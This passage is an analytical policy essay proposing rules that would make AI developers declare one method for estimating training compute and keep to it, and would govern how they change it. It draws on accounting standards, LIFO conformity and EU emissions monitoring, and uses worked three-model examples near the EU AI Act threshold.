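Topic 250 of the current US rulebook, usually called ASC 250, comes from the FASB's 2005 standard. Its starting presumption is that a company will keep any accounting principle it has adopted. A company that wants to change voluntarily must show that the new principle is "preferable", and a new method of applying an old principle counts as a change of principle. As under IAS 8, the company recalculates earlier years unless that is impracticable.

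The two regimes differ more over changes that fall between a policy and an estimate. The standard example is depreciation, which spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years a company uses it. Suppose a company buys a machine for $1,000 and expects it to last five years and then be worthless. It starts with the straight-line method, which charges the same amount each year. After two years, its production records show that the machine does most of its work early in its life, so the company decides to base each year's charge on use. It expects 50% of the remaining work in year 3, 30% in year 4 and 20% in year 5.

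| Year | Straight-line throughout | Change in year 3, under either regime | As if the company had always charged by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $200 | $350 |
| 2 | $200 | $200 | $250 |
| 3 | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| 4 | $200 | $180 | $120 |
| 5 | $200 | $120 | $80 |

Both regimes treat this as a change of estimate, so the company leaves the first two years unchanged and spreads the remaining $600 over the last three. This makes the years much harder to compare, because the annual charge jumps from $200 to $300 in year 3, although it would have fallen from $250 to $200 if the company had used the new method from the start.

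Under IAS 8, the company discloses the new method and its effect, which is $100 more depreciation in year 3, $20 less in year 4 and $80 less in year 5. IAS 8 does not require it to show that the new method is better. (The separate international standard on property and equipment does require the depreciation method to reflect how the company expects to use the asset, so the practical difference from US rules is smaller than it looks.)

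US rules produce the same depreciation figures, but the company must also justify the new method as preferable and explain why in its accounts. Under ASC 250, this is a change of estimate "effected by a change in accounting principle". Some commenters on the draft wanted to be able to justify a new depreciation method on the ground that it was more common in their industry. The FASB refused, and accepts only the ground that the new method better matches how the company uses up the asset. This seems to handle the unclear boundary between a change of policy and a change of estimate better than paragraph 35 of IAS 8 does, because the company gets the simpler arithmetic of an estimate but still has to defend its change of method.

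### The auditor's letter

A company listed in the US that voluntarily makes a material change of method must also file a letter in which its independent accountants state whether they judge the new method preferable in the circumstances. The letter is due with the company's first quarterly report after the change. The SEC introduced this "preferability letter" in the 1970s. *Instruction H(f) and Preferability* (1977), a law review article, describes the aim as permitting only those changes that would improve financial reporting.

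The test depends heavily on the company's own circumstances. SEC staff guidance, which KPMG reproduces, lets an accounting firm support one client's move from FIFO to LIFO and another's from LIFO to FIFO. If companies in apparently similar circumstances switch in opposite directions, the staff will ask what each one considered. Managers' business plans count as justification, even if the managers later abandon them. Neither a tax saving nor common industry practice is enough on its own. A company can't go back to its old method unless it can show that the old method has become preferable, and KPMG warns that frequent changes may indicate an attempt to mask performance.

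In practice, the letter tests whether a company has a respectable reason for the change, and many companies could probably find one. But it does require a second party to sign off on the judgement, and it makes repeated switching awkward. The changes also tend to go in one direction. Audit Analytics' *Trends in Preferability Letters* counted 58 letters about inventory valuation over about five years to 2015, most of them from companies leaving LIFO.

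The letter requirement doesn't cover changes of estimate that involve no change of principle. For example, a company needs no letter to start valuing its employees' share options with a new mathematical model. SEC staff say they would not expect a company to switch models often, and would not accept a change made for the "sole purpose" of lowering the estimate. Proving that this was a company's sole purpose is about as hard as proving that an estimate was not its best judgement.

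### Why consistency is not uniformity

Accountants distinguish between consistency, comparability and uniformity. The IASB's *Comparability of disclosures*, a staff paper, quotes the definitions from the board's Conceptual Framework, which sets out its general principles. Consistency means using the same methods for the same items, either from year to year in one company or across companies in the same year. It serves the goal of comparability, which means that readers can see and understand how items are alike and how they differ. Uniformity means treating everything the same way, which can make comparison worse if it makes different things look alike.

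A taxi may wear out according to how far it travels, and an office building according to its age. Depreciating both in equal yearly amounts would be uniform, but it would hide this difference. Using a different method for each is more informative, and it is consistent as long as the company keeps to both methods.

Paragraph 13 of IAS 8 requires each company to apply its own policies consistently, so a reader can compare one company's results over time, but it doesn't make two companies choose the same policy. If one shop always uses FIFO and another always uses average cost, both comply, and a reader who compares their profits for the same year may still be misled. The disclosure rules help a little, because a company generally has to say which policy it chose when the standards offered several and the item is material.

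Strict consistency would also force companies to keep using poor methods. A young company may choose a crude method because it lacks the systems for a better one. KPMG gives the example of a growing retailer that values its inventory with a rough method until new software can track it in detail, and then moves to average cost. Prohibiting the change would keep the retailer's figures consistent but leave them worse than they need to be.

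Having to recalculate earlier years could discourage companies from improving their methods. Some commenters on the FASB's draft raised this objection, and others feared that frequent revisions would weaken confidence in published accounts. The FASB kept the requirement because it gave more weight to consistent figures across years. But neither board made the requirement absolute. Under paragraph 27 of IAS 8, a company may adopt a better policy even if it cannot apply it to any earlier year.

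## Declaring one method and keeping it across models and reports

A declared-method rule would require AI developers to keep using the method they declared for estimating training compute, much as accounting standards require companies to apply their accounting methods consistently. The developer of models A, B and C would have to accept whatever figures its declared method gave for all three.

The rule would require a developer to use the same estimation method for all its models and in all its reports. The developer could not then pick whichever method gives the lower estimate for each new model, or use one method to give officials a low figure and another to give investors a high one.

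### What the developer declares

A declaration should name both the formula and the variant used, because variants can give different results. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements incident to adoption and use of LIFO inventory method* (2012) concerns a business that starts the year with ten items that cost 10 cents each, buys ten more at prices rising from 11 to 14 cents, and ends the year with 15. Under LIFO, the business values ten of the 15 at 10 cents each. It may value the other five at the year's latest prices, its earliest prices or its average price, which makes the total $1.69, $1.61 or $1.65, but it must then keep using the variant it picked.

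A developer that declared only "the hardware-based method" could still take utilisation from the chips' counters for one model and from the model's design for the next, which can change the total by a third. The declaration would therefore have to state which operations count as useful work, whether the developer measures or assumes utilisation, which periods it averages over, and which peak speed it uses when a run mixes number formats. A developer that declared the architecture-based method would have to state how it counts active parameters and whether it includes attention operations.

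Training also has several phases, and the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) let developers use either method "as appropriate to what is being estimated". This is reasonable, because tokens may be easy to count in pre-training while chip-hours may be easier to track in a complicated later phase. But it also lets a developer choose the lower figure for each phase. Suppose the estimates for one model, in units of 10^25 FLOP, are:

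| Phase | Architecture-based | Hardware-based | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Post-training | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.92 |

Either method alone puts the model over the threshold, but a mixture of the two puts it under. The declaration should therefore specify a method for each phase and give a technical reason for any mixture.

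### When, to whom and for which models

A developer should declare its method before it knows which one will give the lower figure. The start of a training run is too late, because by then the developer has chosen the model's size and the amount of data, reserved the chips and estimated the utilisation it will achieve. Erben and colleagues note that developers can project both estimates before training, so a developer could calculate both and declare the method that gives the lower figure.

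A better safeguard is to make one declaration cover many models, including some the developer has not yet planned. Take the earlier model of two unbiased methods, whose errors on the log scale have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Now suppose that a developer can foresee both estimates for all n models that its declaration will cover, and declares the method with the lower average. If the errors are unrelated from one model to the next, the average error of each method has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. The expected shortfall in the average reported logarithm is therefore:

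σ√((1 − ρ)/(πn))

With σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0, the typical report is about 16% too low if the declaration covers one model, 8% if it covers four and 5% if it covers nine. If a developer had perfect foresight and made a separate declaration for each model, its reports would be as low as under free choice.

A declaration could instead cover a model family, a group of closely related models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families because closely related models often behave alike. Models in a family also tend to share an architecture and a logging system, so one method would usually suit them all. But the developer decides where a family ends, so it could start a new one whenever the old method became inconvenient.

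It is safest to have each developer declare one method for all its models, except those the method cannot handle. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. A declared-method rule would need a similar definition, or a company could train its next model through a subsidiary that had declared a different method.

The AI Office is the obvious body to receive declarations in the EU. Developers would need to send it a separate, dated filing, because it might never see a method recorded only in the documentation of a model below 10^25 FLOP, and could not easily tell when the developer had chosen it. This requirement might apply to any developer planning a model above 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission already encourages developers to talk informally with the AI Office during training, but those conversations would be poor evidence of what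 a developer had committed to. The filing could be public, since it would describe a method and need not reveal the size of any model.

### One method for officials, customers and investors

Model A is below the threshold under both methods, at 0.80 by the architecture formula and 0.95 by the hardware formula. Suppose a customer plans to use 0.30 to adapt it. That is more than a third of 0.80 but less than a third of 0.95, so the customer would take on a provider's obligations only under the architecture formula. Without a consistency rule, the developer could report 0.80 in its own documentation and quote 0.95 to the customer. If it had to use one method for all reports, it could help the customer only by using the hardware formula everywhere, which would put model C above the threshold at 1.15.

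A developer that must use the same method in every report has to choose between a low compute figure and a high one. Suppose a low figure spares it duties worth d, and a high figure brings it customers and publicity worth g. It gains d + g if it can give different figures to different readers, but only the larger of the two if it must use one method.

The rule therefore costs the developer the smaller of d and g, which may be small. If the duties would cost €20 million and the publicity is worth €1 million, the developer will still choose the low method and give up the publicity. The two motives offset each other well only when they are about equally strong.

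A developer that uses one method may still report different numbers, because readers ask for different things. The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For models without systemic risk, it counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes work such as generating private synthetic data. California also counts integer operations.

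US taxpayers may sometimes treat an item differently in their accounts and their tax returns, but they must be able to reconcile the two, according to *Changes in Accounting Methods* (2021), a manual for examiners at the IRS, the US tax authority. AI developers could follow the same rule. If a developer told investors that a project took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and told the AI Office that it took 1.1 × 10^25, it would have to show that the other 0.4 × 10^25 was compute the EU excludes, such as compute for evaluations and failed experiments. A difference caused by changing the utilisation assumption would break the rule.

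### The LIFO conformity rule

American companies have been subject to a rule of this kind since 1939. When prices are rising, LIFO lowers both profit and tax, so a company would prefer to use LIFO for its tax return and FIFO for its reports to shareholders. The conformity rule prevents this by generally requiring a company that uses LIFO on its tax return to also use it when reporting annual profit to shareholders and creditors. If the company doesn't, the IRS may make it stop using LIFO for tax, according to the agency's *LIFO Conformity* (2020).

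The rule began as a compromise. The textbook chapter *The Selection of a Cost Flow Assumption for Reporting Purposes* explains that companies could use LIFO for tax but were expected to avoid it because it would make them look less healthy to investors. Many chose it anyway. In *Testimony of George A. Plesko*, Plesko (2006) told a US Senate committee that the share of large listed companies using LIFO for at least some stock peaked at just under 70% in the early 1980s, after a period of high inflation. *Choice of Inventory Method and the Self-Selection Bias* estimates that the LIFO companies in its sample saved an average of $282 million in tax, after allowing for the fact that companies did not choose their method at random.

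The rule may still have deterred some companies. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, notes that LIFO can lead managers to choose FIFO instead because it lowers reported income. According to Plesko, the share of large companies using LIFO for some of their inventory had fallen to about 40% by the end of 2004. CFO Brew (2023) reports that about 16% of S&P 500 companies used LIFO in 2021, and 53% used FIFO. These figures come from different samples, and lower inflation alone would have made LIFO less attractive, so the decline is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

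Better evidence comes from a consultation on the international accounting standard for inventories. According to Plesko, the only public letters in favour of LIFO came from countries that allowed it for tax. Nobody without a tax benefit argued that it improved financial reports. Many American companies would therefore probably have reported FIFO profits to shareholders if the law had allowed it. None of this is a proper test, which would compare similar companies with and without the rule.

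The history of LIFO suggests that a conformity rule gives companies a reason to avoid a convenient method but does not lead them to choose an accurate one. Companies accept lower reported profits if the tax saving is large enough. Similarly, developers with the most to lose from the systemic-risk duties would probably still declare whichever method they expected to give low compute figures.

If legislators copied the LIFO conformity rule, one of its exceptions would also be useful for compute. A company may tell analysts that its earnings were $6.00 a share and would have been $8.20 under FIFO, provided that it labels the second figure as supplementary and states its assumptions. Similarly, a developer could publish an alternative estimate beside its declared one, so that officials could see how much the two methods' results differed.

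Other LIFO exemptions would seriously weaken a compute rule. The Journal of Accountancy reports that a company can give non-LIFO figures to agencies such as the Bureau of the Census, because they keep the information confidential. Forecasts are also exempt, because they don't report actual profit. EU notifications are confidential, and developers often have to make them before training, so copying these two exemptions would exclude some of the most important reports. The IRS also allows a company to use one variant of LIFO for its accounts and another for its taxes. A similar exemption in a compute rule would let a developer give investors figures based on chip utilisation and give officials figures based on the model's design.

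### Methods that need a regulator's approval

Companies in the EU's emissions trading system must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so they too gain from a low estimate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) requires each operator to write a monitoring plan and have a public authority approve it. The operator must keep using the same methods and data sets unless the authority approves a change or an exemption. This description is based on the text that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The EU has amended the regulation since 2018, most recently in May 2025 according to FAOLEX, a United Nations database of laws.

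A monitoring plan is much more specific than the name of a method. The operator has to show that its data will be accurate enough, name the post responsible for each procedure, and state where it keeps the records and which computer system it uses. A power station may calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns or measure the gas in its chimney. It needs approval to switch between the two methods or to change a default value in its plan's calculation. Compute estimation is closely parallel, since the architecture formula is a calculation, chip logs are measurements, and an assumed utilisation of 50% is a default value.

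Independent verifiers then check the emissions report. Under the EU's verification rules on EUR-Lex (2021), departing from the approved plan is itself a "non-conformity", so a verifier doesn't have to prove that the operator meant to lower its figure. A similar rule would help an official who suspected a developer of choosing a method for its result, because the official would only need to compare the estimate with the filed plan.

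If an operator isn't sure whether a change needs approval, it has to monitor under both the old and the new plan until the authority decides. A British amendment, *Modifications to Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/2066*, also requires the operator to keep both sets of results.

Better Regulation's *Article 75b Monitoring plans* reproduces a provision that normally requires companies supplying fuel for road transport and buildings to submit their plans at least four months before they start. Erben and colleagues estimate that a modern training run lasts two to four months, so a developer that needed a new plan for every model might wait longer for approval than it spent on training. A single plan covering all of a developer's models would avoid most of this delay. A plan for each model would also be less useful than a plan for each power station, because a power station reports every year under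 the same plan, while a model may need only one final estimate.

US income tax rules give taxpayers more freedom at the start. According to the IRS, a taxpayer may adopt any permissible method in its first return but needs consent to change it later. It has to apply during the tax year in which it wants to switch, and it has no right to change its method for earlier years. In one case, the IRS concluded that an energy company could not use new treatments of its foreign oil and gas expenses because it had not asked for consent first.

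A taxpayer that uses an improper method in two consecutive returns has established a method, so it needs the tax authority's consent to stop using it. A similar rule could be useful for compute when a developer never filed a declaration. The regulator could treat the method in the developer's first two reports as the declared one. The tax authority doesn't accept a bad method just because the taxpayer applies it consistently, and a compute regulator shouldn't either.

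When a business changes its tax accounting method, a single adjustment can correct for the change, but compute estimates have no equivalent. Suppose a business that records payments when cash changes hands starts recording them when they fall due. At the changeover, customers owe it $120,000 and it owes suppliers $100,000. Without a correction, neither amount would ever be counted in its taxable income, so the business adds the $20,000 difference, usually spread over four years. This works because a tax method mostly affects when income is counted. But a compute estimate determines whether a particular model carries legal duties, and adjusting the next model's total can't make up for duties that should have applied to the last one.

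Requiring approval would give the AI Office more work, though few companies train models near the threshold. Officials could also find it awkward to object to figures produced by a method they had approved.

### The three models under a fixed method

In the three-model example, free choice kept every model below the threshold of 1. A fixed method changes the result:

| Model | Free choice | Architecture method throughout | Hardware method throughout |
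|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.85 | **1.10** | 0.85 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | **1.15** |

Only model B is above the threshold under the architecture method, and only model C is above it under the hardware method. The rule stops the developer from switching methods to keep both below the threshold, as it was designed to do. But whichever method the developer declares, one model that would exceed the threshold under the other method stays below it.

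Fixing the method also changes the apparent trend. Free choice of method gave three totals that rose steadily. With the architecture method, compute rises and then falls, while with the hardware method it falls and then rises. Each series at least uses the same method throughout, so a reader can investigate why it changed.

A developer that could plan far enough ahead would declare whichever method suited its plans. If it intended to train only A and B, it would declare the hardware method and report 0.95 and 0.85. If it intended to train only A and C, it would declare the architecture method and report 0.80 and 0.90. In both cases, no model would exceed the threshold. This again favours a declaration that lasts for years, since a developer is unlikely to know the estimates for models it hasn't designed yet.

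A long declaration doesn't remove a steady bias, however. The earlier formula assumed that a method's errors were unrelated from one model to the next. In practice, a developer whose logs always omit restarts will underestimate its chip-hours every time. Suppose half the variance of each method's error comes from a part that is the same for all the developer's models, and half from a part that varies. The standard deviation of the average error over n models is then:

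√(σ²/2 + σ²/(2n))

With the same values as before, a developer that foresaw everything could report figures about 12% too low over nine models, compared with 5% when the errors were unrelated. The shortfall would never drop below about 11%, however many models the declaration covered. The developer wouldn't need much foresight to achieve this, because it could learn from a few earlier models which method usually gave the lower figure.

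The rule also would not make developers comparable with each other. If two companies trained identical versions of A, B and C but declared different methods, one would have to notify the Commission about B and the other about C, even though both had followed the rule.

### Whether the regulator should prescribe the method

The regulator could instead choose one method for every developer. Developers could then no longer pick the one that suited them, and estimates for identical models would be much closer. This would serve the aim of Casper and colleagues, who want accounting standards that work consistently across companies and jurisdictions. A steady bias would also matter less if every developer shared it, because legislators could allow for it when setting the threshold.

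The US income tax regulations take the opposite view, that "no uniform method of accounting can be prescribed for all taxpayers" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). But taxpayers include farmers, banks and shipping companies, while AI models trained with about 10^25 FLOP are far fewer and more alike. The case against prescribing one method for estimating their training compute therefore has to rest on differences between the models.

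Some of these differences are large. The formula 6 × P × D suits language models that use each parameter once per token. An image model may apply the same nine parameters at every position in a picture, which takes about 450,000 multiplications for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The parameter count is therefore a poor measure of the computation. Erben and colleagues also give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which ran its network many times to evaluate positions during training. A regulator could prescribe a more general formula, such as the number of passes through the network multiplied by the operations in each pass. The developer would then have to decide how to count those operations, so it would still have some discretion.

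Compute bought through an API is even harder to estimate. Suppose a developer pays to use another company's model through an API, without having a copy of it, and generates private training data. The compute used counts towards the EU total, but the developer has no chip logs for the hardware formula and may not know the model's size for the architecture formula. Casper and colleagues would let it make a reasonable estimate from the context and the market value of compute. If it paid $2 million and a chip-hour costs $2, the bill would cover a million H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If half the bill was the seller's profit, the figure would be 0.7 × 10^24. No prescribed formula could remove that uncertainty unless the seller disclosed more.

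For the compute that developers run themselves, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method. They argue that it is simple to apply, captures the work whatever the training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their designs. Officials could also check a rough hardware estimate with chip suppliers, whereas checking an architecture estimate requires the model's design and dataset size, which developers often keep secret.

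These are good reasons, but chip logs fit the Commission's counting boundary badly. The Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. Chip logs cannot separate this work from counted work on the same chips, so a developer would have to run the two on separate hardware. Erben and colleagues recognise the problem and advise against excluding particular techniques from the definition, but the Commission has excluded several. With those exclusions, the architecture method is often the better fit, even though officials would find it harder to check.

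The annex to the same study proposes something different, which is to calculate both estimates and take their harmonic mean. For a hardware estimate h and an architecture estimate a, this is:

2 / (1/h + 1/a)

The result always lies between the two estimates, slightly closer to the lower one. It is 0.87 for A, 0.96 for B and 1.01 for C, so only C exceeds the threshold, by 0.01. Rounded to the two significant figures that the Commission asks for, C would be exactly on the threshold. Averaging removes the choice between methods, but a developer could still lower the result by choosing different inputs, and would need records for both methods.

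The emissions rules suggest a more flexible form of prescription. They set accuracy requirements and let an operator argue that a method is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive, but the authority decides. Whether a method is too expensive depends partly on a calculation. Suppose a plant emits 50,000 tonnes a year and a better meter would cut its uncertainty from 5% to 2.5%. Under the British text, the improvement is worth 2.5% of 50,000 tonnes at €20 a tonne, or €25,000 a year. If the meter would cost more than that each year, the operator can keep the old one.

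A compute regulator could similarly prescribe the architecture method for pre-training ordinary language models, and let developers declare a method for everything else or argue for an exception. This would make developers' estimates comparable where the formula works well, without forcing it onto models it doesn't fit. Erben and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, already took a significant share of the compute that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its reasoning model. If a larger share of compute moves into phases like this, more of the total would depend on methods that developers chose themselves.

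## Changing the method, explaining the change and restating earlier figures

If a declaration lasts for years, its method will eventually stop suiting the developer's models. The developer may start keeping better logs, or train a kind of model that its old formula does not describe. Banning any change of method would keep the developer's figures consistent but make them increasingly wrong, while allowing changes at any time would make the declaration pointless. Accounting standards deal with the same problem, but copying their wording would do little to solve it for compute estimates.

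### How accounting standards would class a switch

The hardware-based and architecture-based formulas both estimate the number of operations used in training, so switching between them would be a change of estimate under the IASB's standard IAS 8. A change in what the developer counts would be a change of policy.

| What the developer does | Likely class under IAS 8 | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
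| Starts to include failed experiments | Change of policy | Recalculated |
| Replaces chip-hours with parameters and tokens | Change of estimate (new technique) | Left alone |
| Raises its assumed utilisation from 35% to 40% | Change of estimate (new input) | Left alone |
| Finds a month of logs that it had overlooked | Error | Corrected if material |

Some changes fit two rows. A developer that used to take utilisation from the model's design and now takes it from the chips' counters has changed an input but has also begun to count recomputation. IAS 8 treats doubtful cases as changes of estimate, so here too, the developer would not restate its earlier figures.

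If the EU copied these rules and the developer in the three-model example used the architecture formula for A, the hardware formula for B and the architecture formula again for C, the developer would still report 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. It would have to disclose that each switch lowered the figure by 0.25, so a careful official could work out that the old method gave 1.10 for B and 1.15 for C. But the reported figures would not change, so all three models would remain below the threshold.

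The developer might even avoid disclosing the switch. IAS 8 requires consistent policies, and its disclosure rule for estimates applies to revisions. The developer could argue that it had never estimated B before and so had nothing to revise. Even if it did disclose the switch, it would probably do so in technical documentation that the AI Office sees only if it asks.

The international rules on fair value, the price an asset would fetch today, are a closer parallel. IFRS 13 requires companies to apply their valuation techniques consistently. A company may change its technique if the result is "equally or more representative" of fair value, for example because new information has become available, old information is no longer available, or techniques have improved. Since "equally" is enough, a company can replace a good technique with one that is no better, as the developer in the example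 does. The standard also waives the usual disclosures for these changes.

This leniency may do little harm with assets, because companies have to check their techniques against market prices. If a company pays a fair price of $100 for a share in an unlisted firm, it must adjust its technique so that it gives $100 on the day of purchase. A training run has no market price that would show how many operations it took.

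The American preferability test, which also covers new depreciation methods, is stricter. Under a similar test, the developer would have the awkward task of explaining why chip-hours suited B better, and then why parameters and tokens suited C better. But a compute formula also resembles a model for valuing share options, which companies can change without a preferability letter. A regulator that wanted the stricter test for compute would have to say so.

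### How companies use changes of estimate

Disclosure alone might be enough if it stopped companies from abusing changes of estimate. Researchers can study whether it does because American companies must disclose each material change and its effect on profit. They can subtract that effect to find the profit the company would otherwise have reported, then compare the result with stock analysts' forecasts.

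*Do Firms Time Changes in Accounting Estimates to Manage Earnings?* (Chung, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) found that 28.1% of the changes that raised profit turned a missed forecast into a met one. According to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, the study covered 4,452 changes at 1,997 companies between 2006 and 2018, and compared the quarters in which a company made a change with its other quarters. The further a company was below the forecast, the more likely it was to make a change that raised profit, and this probability dropped once it had met the forecast. If companies revised their estimates only to make them more accurate, the timing should have been unrelated to the forecast. Companies made more changes that lowered profit when they were well above the forecast and could absorb the loss, or when the quarter was already so bad that more bad news would matter little.

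Chung and colleagues assume that most of the changes were reasonable and that managers mainly manipulated the timing. A compute rule that tested only whether a new method is reasonable would therefore not catch a developer that picked a convenient moment to adopt it.

The 28.1% probably overstates the abuse, since some honest changes would have lifted companies over a forecast by chance. *Mandatory Disclosure and Management Discretion* (Albrecht, Kim and Lee, 2020) offers a way to gauge this by comparing changes in both directions. It found a material change in 2,293 of 72,626 company quarters. Upward changes added an average of 9.3 cents to earnings per share, and downward changes subtracted an average of 9.7 cents.

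Upward changes cut the share of companies missing the forecast by 26 percentage points, from 55% to 29%, while downward changes raised it by only 9 points, from 34% to 43%. If companies had timed these changes at random, about as many should have crossed the forecast in each direction. If chance accounts for 9 of the 26 points, deliberate timing accounts for about 17, or roughly 200 of the 1,170 upward changes. The true number may well be lower, because companies that put off downward changes in bad quarters make the 9-point figure smaller than chance alone would.

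Alternatively, analysts may have expected the changes and already included them in their forecasts. Profit without an upward change would then automatically fall short of the forecast. Albrecht and colleagues tested this and found that companies were more likely to meet forecasts in quarters with upward changes, which should not happen if analysts had fully anticipated them.

Disclosure had some effect. Investors rewarded companies less for meeting a forecast if they had needed a change of estimate to do it, but only by about 1.4 percentage points out of 9.4. Reports with an upward change were also 23% more likely to prompt questions from the SEC and 26% more likely to contain misstatements. Investors reduced the reward more when companies published the change on the same day as their results, but about two-thirds of the companies announced their results first and filed the full report later.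 A developer should therefore have to disclose a change of method together with the figure it affects.

Companies need not keep their old estimates, since a change can make a figure more accurate even when its timing is suspiciously convenient. A later version of this research, published in 2024, found that profit after a change predicted future cash flows better than profit before it, according to Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) in *The Role of General Counsels in the Implementation of Changes in Accounting Estimates*. It also found that companies often timed the changes to meet forecasts.

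### Who approves the change

Yu and colleagues asked whether senior lawyers restrain this behaviour. They studied 84,638 company quarters from 2006 to 2022, comparing companies whose chief lawyer was among the five best-paid executives with other companies. Companies made an upward change in 1.7% of quarters. When a company with a highly paid chief lawyer was about to miss its forecast by two cents or less, the probability of an upward change rose by 0.9 percentage points, significantly more than at other companies.

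At the companies with senior lawyers, profit after an upward change predicted cash flows slightly less well than profit before it, while at the others it predicted them slightly better. The lawyers seem to have made changes easier to defend without making them more accurate. The effect was concentrated in companies with few analysts, a weak culture of integrity or an auditor who did not specialise in their industry. An AI developer with good lawyers could similarly write a persuasive case for almost any change of method, so a regulator should ask to see the calculations as well as the reasons.

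Outside auditors are also only a partial safeguard. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) studied 1,528 companies that changed auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015. In the three years before the switch, about 2.0% of the companies a year made a discretionary change of estimate that raised profit, compared with about 4.5% a year in the three years after. Changes of estimate that outsiders forced on the companies, such as through a lawsuit settlement, did not become more common. Companies that made discretionary profit-raising changes after switching auditors were also more likely to have to correct their profits downward later.

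DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knowingly went along with their clients or knew too little about them. In either case, a compute rule should not let developers choose or replace the person who approves their changes of method.

### How far the evidence applies to developers

A compute threshold resembles a profit forecast in that a small difference in the reported figure can have large consequences. The threshold may be easier to aim for, because analysts can revise their forecasts until the results come out, while the 10^25 threshold has been in the AI Act since 2024 and developers can plan around it years ahead. Listed companies also publish figures every quarter, have auditors and answer to investors who can sell their shares, whereas a developer below the threshold may never publish its estimate.

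Researchers also needed thousands of quarters to find these patterns, but a regulator would see only a handful of switches. If an honest switch is equally likely to raise or lower the figure, a developer would have to lower it with five switches in a row before the probability of this happening by chance fell below 5% (½^5 is about 3%). At one switch every two years, that would take about a decade. The regulator therefore has to judge each switch separately, and the rules should ensure that developers gain little from a badly justified one.

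### A procedure for changing methods

The list of reasons in IFRS 13 is a good starting point for a compute rule, but the rule should drop the word "equally", so that a developer could change its method only if the new one was more accurate for its current and future models. The new method might be more accurate because the developer has installed counters that record what its chips do, or because a cloud provider has stopped supplying logs needed for the old method. The developer could go back to its old method only if it had a new reason.

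A move to longer training texts could also justify changing the method, because the simple architecture formula omits attention. The omission mattered little for Llama 3.1 405B, since only about 5% of its training used texts of around 131,000 tokens, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer that trained mostly on texts of this length would need a more detailed formula.

The developer should report the model that prompted the switch under both methods and explain the gap. For model C, the hardware method gives 1.15 and the architecture method gives 0.90. Suppose the developer's records show that recomputation accounts for 0.13 of the difference and model evaluations for 0.04. The European Commission lets developers leave out both. Doing so would lower the hardware figure to 0.98, which is below the threshold, without a change of method, but the developer would have to leave the same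 work out of its figures for A and B. It would still need to explain the remaining 0.08 difference between the two methods.

The old method's figure should count until the regulator accepts the reason for the switch. But if the new method gives a higher figure and the developer believes it, the new figure should count immediately, because the Act's threshold applies to the compute actually used. If the old method cannot produce a figure for the model, the developer should say why, and the regulator could ask for a rough figure from another method.

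Once the regulator accepts the new method, the developer should restate the compute figures for its earlier models. IAS 8 doesn't require this for a change of estimate, and when companies do recalculate earlier figures, it forbids them from using hindsight. The case for these rules is much weaker for compute, because the number of operations in a finished training run is fixed and a better method gives a better measurement of it. What the developer knew at the time should affect only whether it deserves a penalty for the old figure.

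Restating the figure for every model would waste time. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two. On that basis, a switch is unlikely to move a model across the threshold unless its reported figure was between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule could therefore be limited to models in this range that are still on the market. The developer would need chip-hours and utilisation for one method, and parameters and tokens for the other. Erben and colleagues already recommend that developers keep most of these records.

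Developers should restate their figures from the records of each run rather than from standard assumptions. For example, switching to the hardware method with the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation would put the first Apertus model over the threshold, but the new estimate would be less accurate than the one it replaced.

If a restated figure puts an earlier model over the threshold, the developer should notify the Commission and take on the extra duties from then on. It should not be fined if its original estimate was reasonable, because that would give developers a strong reason not to improve their methods. If a restated figure puts a model below the threshold, the developer should keep meeting the extra duties until the Commission has checked the new figure.

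Restatement can also affect customers. A customer that used 0.30 to adapt model A would be below the one-third limit under the developer's published figure of 0.95 but above it under the restated figure of 0.80. Imposing new obligations on the customer for this reason would be unfair, so the rule should let customers rely on the figure that was current when they adapted the model.

### Errors and ordinary updates

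A developer should correct an error immediately and doesn't need permission to do so. To tell an error from a change of method, it can rerun the old method with the information it had, or should have had, at the time. If the figure changes, the original contained an error. If only a different formula changes the figure, the developer is switching methods. A developer that finds an error while preparing a switch should correct it first, so that the comparison between the two methods is fair.

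A 2% error is well within the Commission's 30% margin, but it can change whether a model crosses the threshold, for example if the reported figure is 0.99 times the threshold and the correct one is 1.01 times. A compute rule should therefore treat an error of any size as material if correcting it would move a model across the threshold. It could also adopt the principle in IAS 8 that a deliberate error breaks the rules even if it is trivial.

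Updating an estimate with better inputs should be easier still. Before training, a developer may expect to use 6 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which comes to about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the run takes 7 million hours at 42%, the total is about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The method hasn't changed, so the developer just reports the new figure and has no reason to restate figures for other models.

### One switch worked through

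Suppose the developer in the three-model example declared the hardware method and has reported 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The hardware method gives 1.15 for C, and just before reporting C, the developer asks to switch to the architecture method.

| Model | No switch | Switch under IAS 8's rules for estimates | Switch with restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | **1.10** |
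| C | **1.15** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

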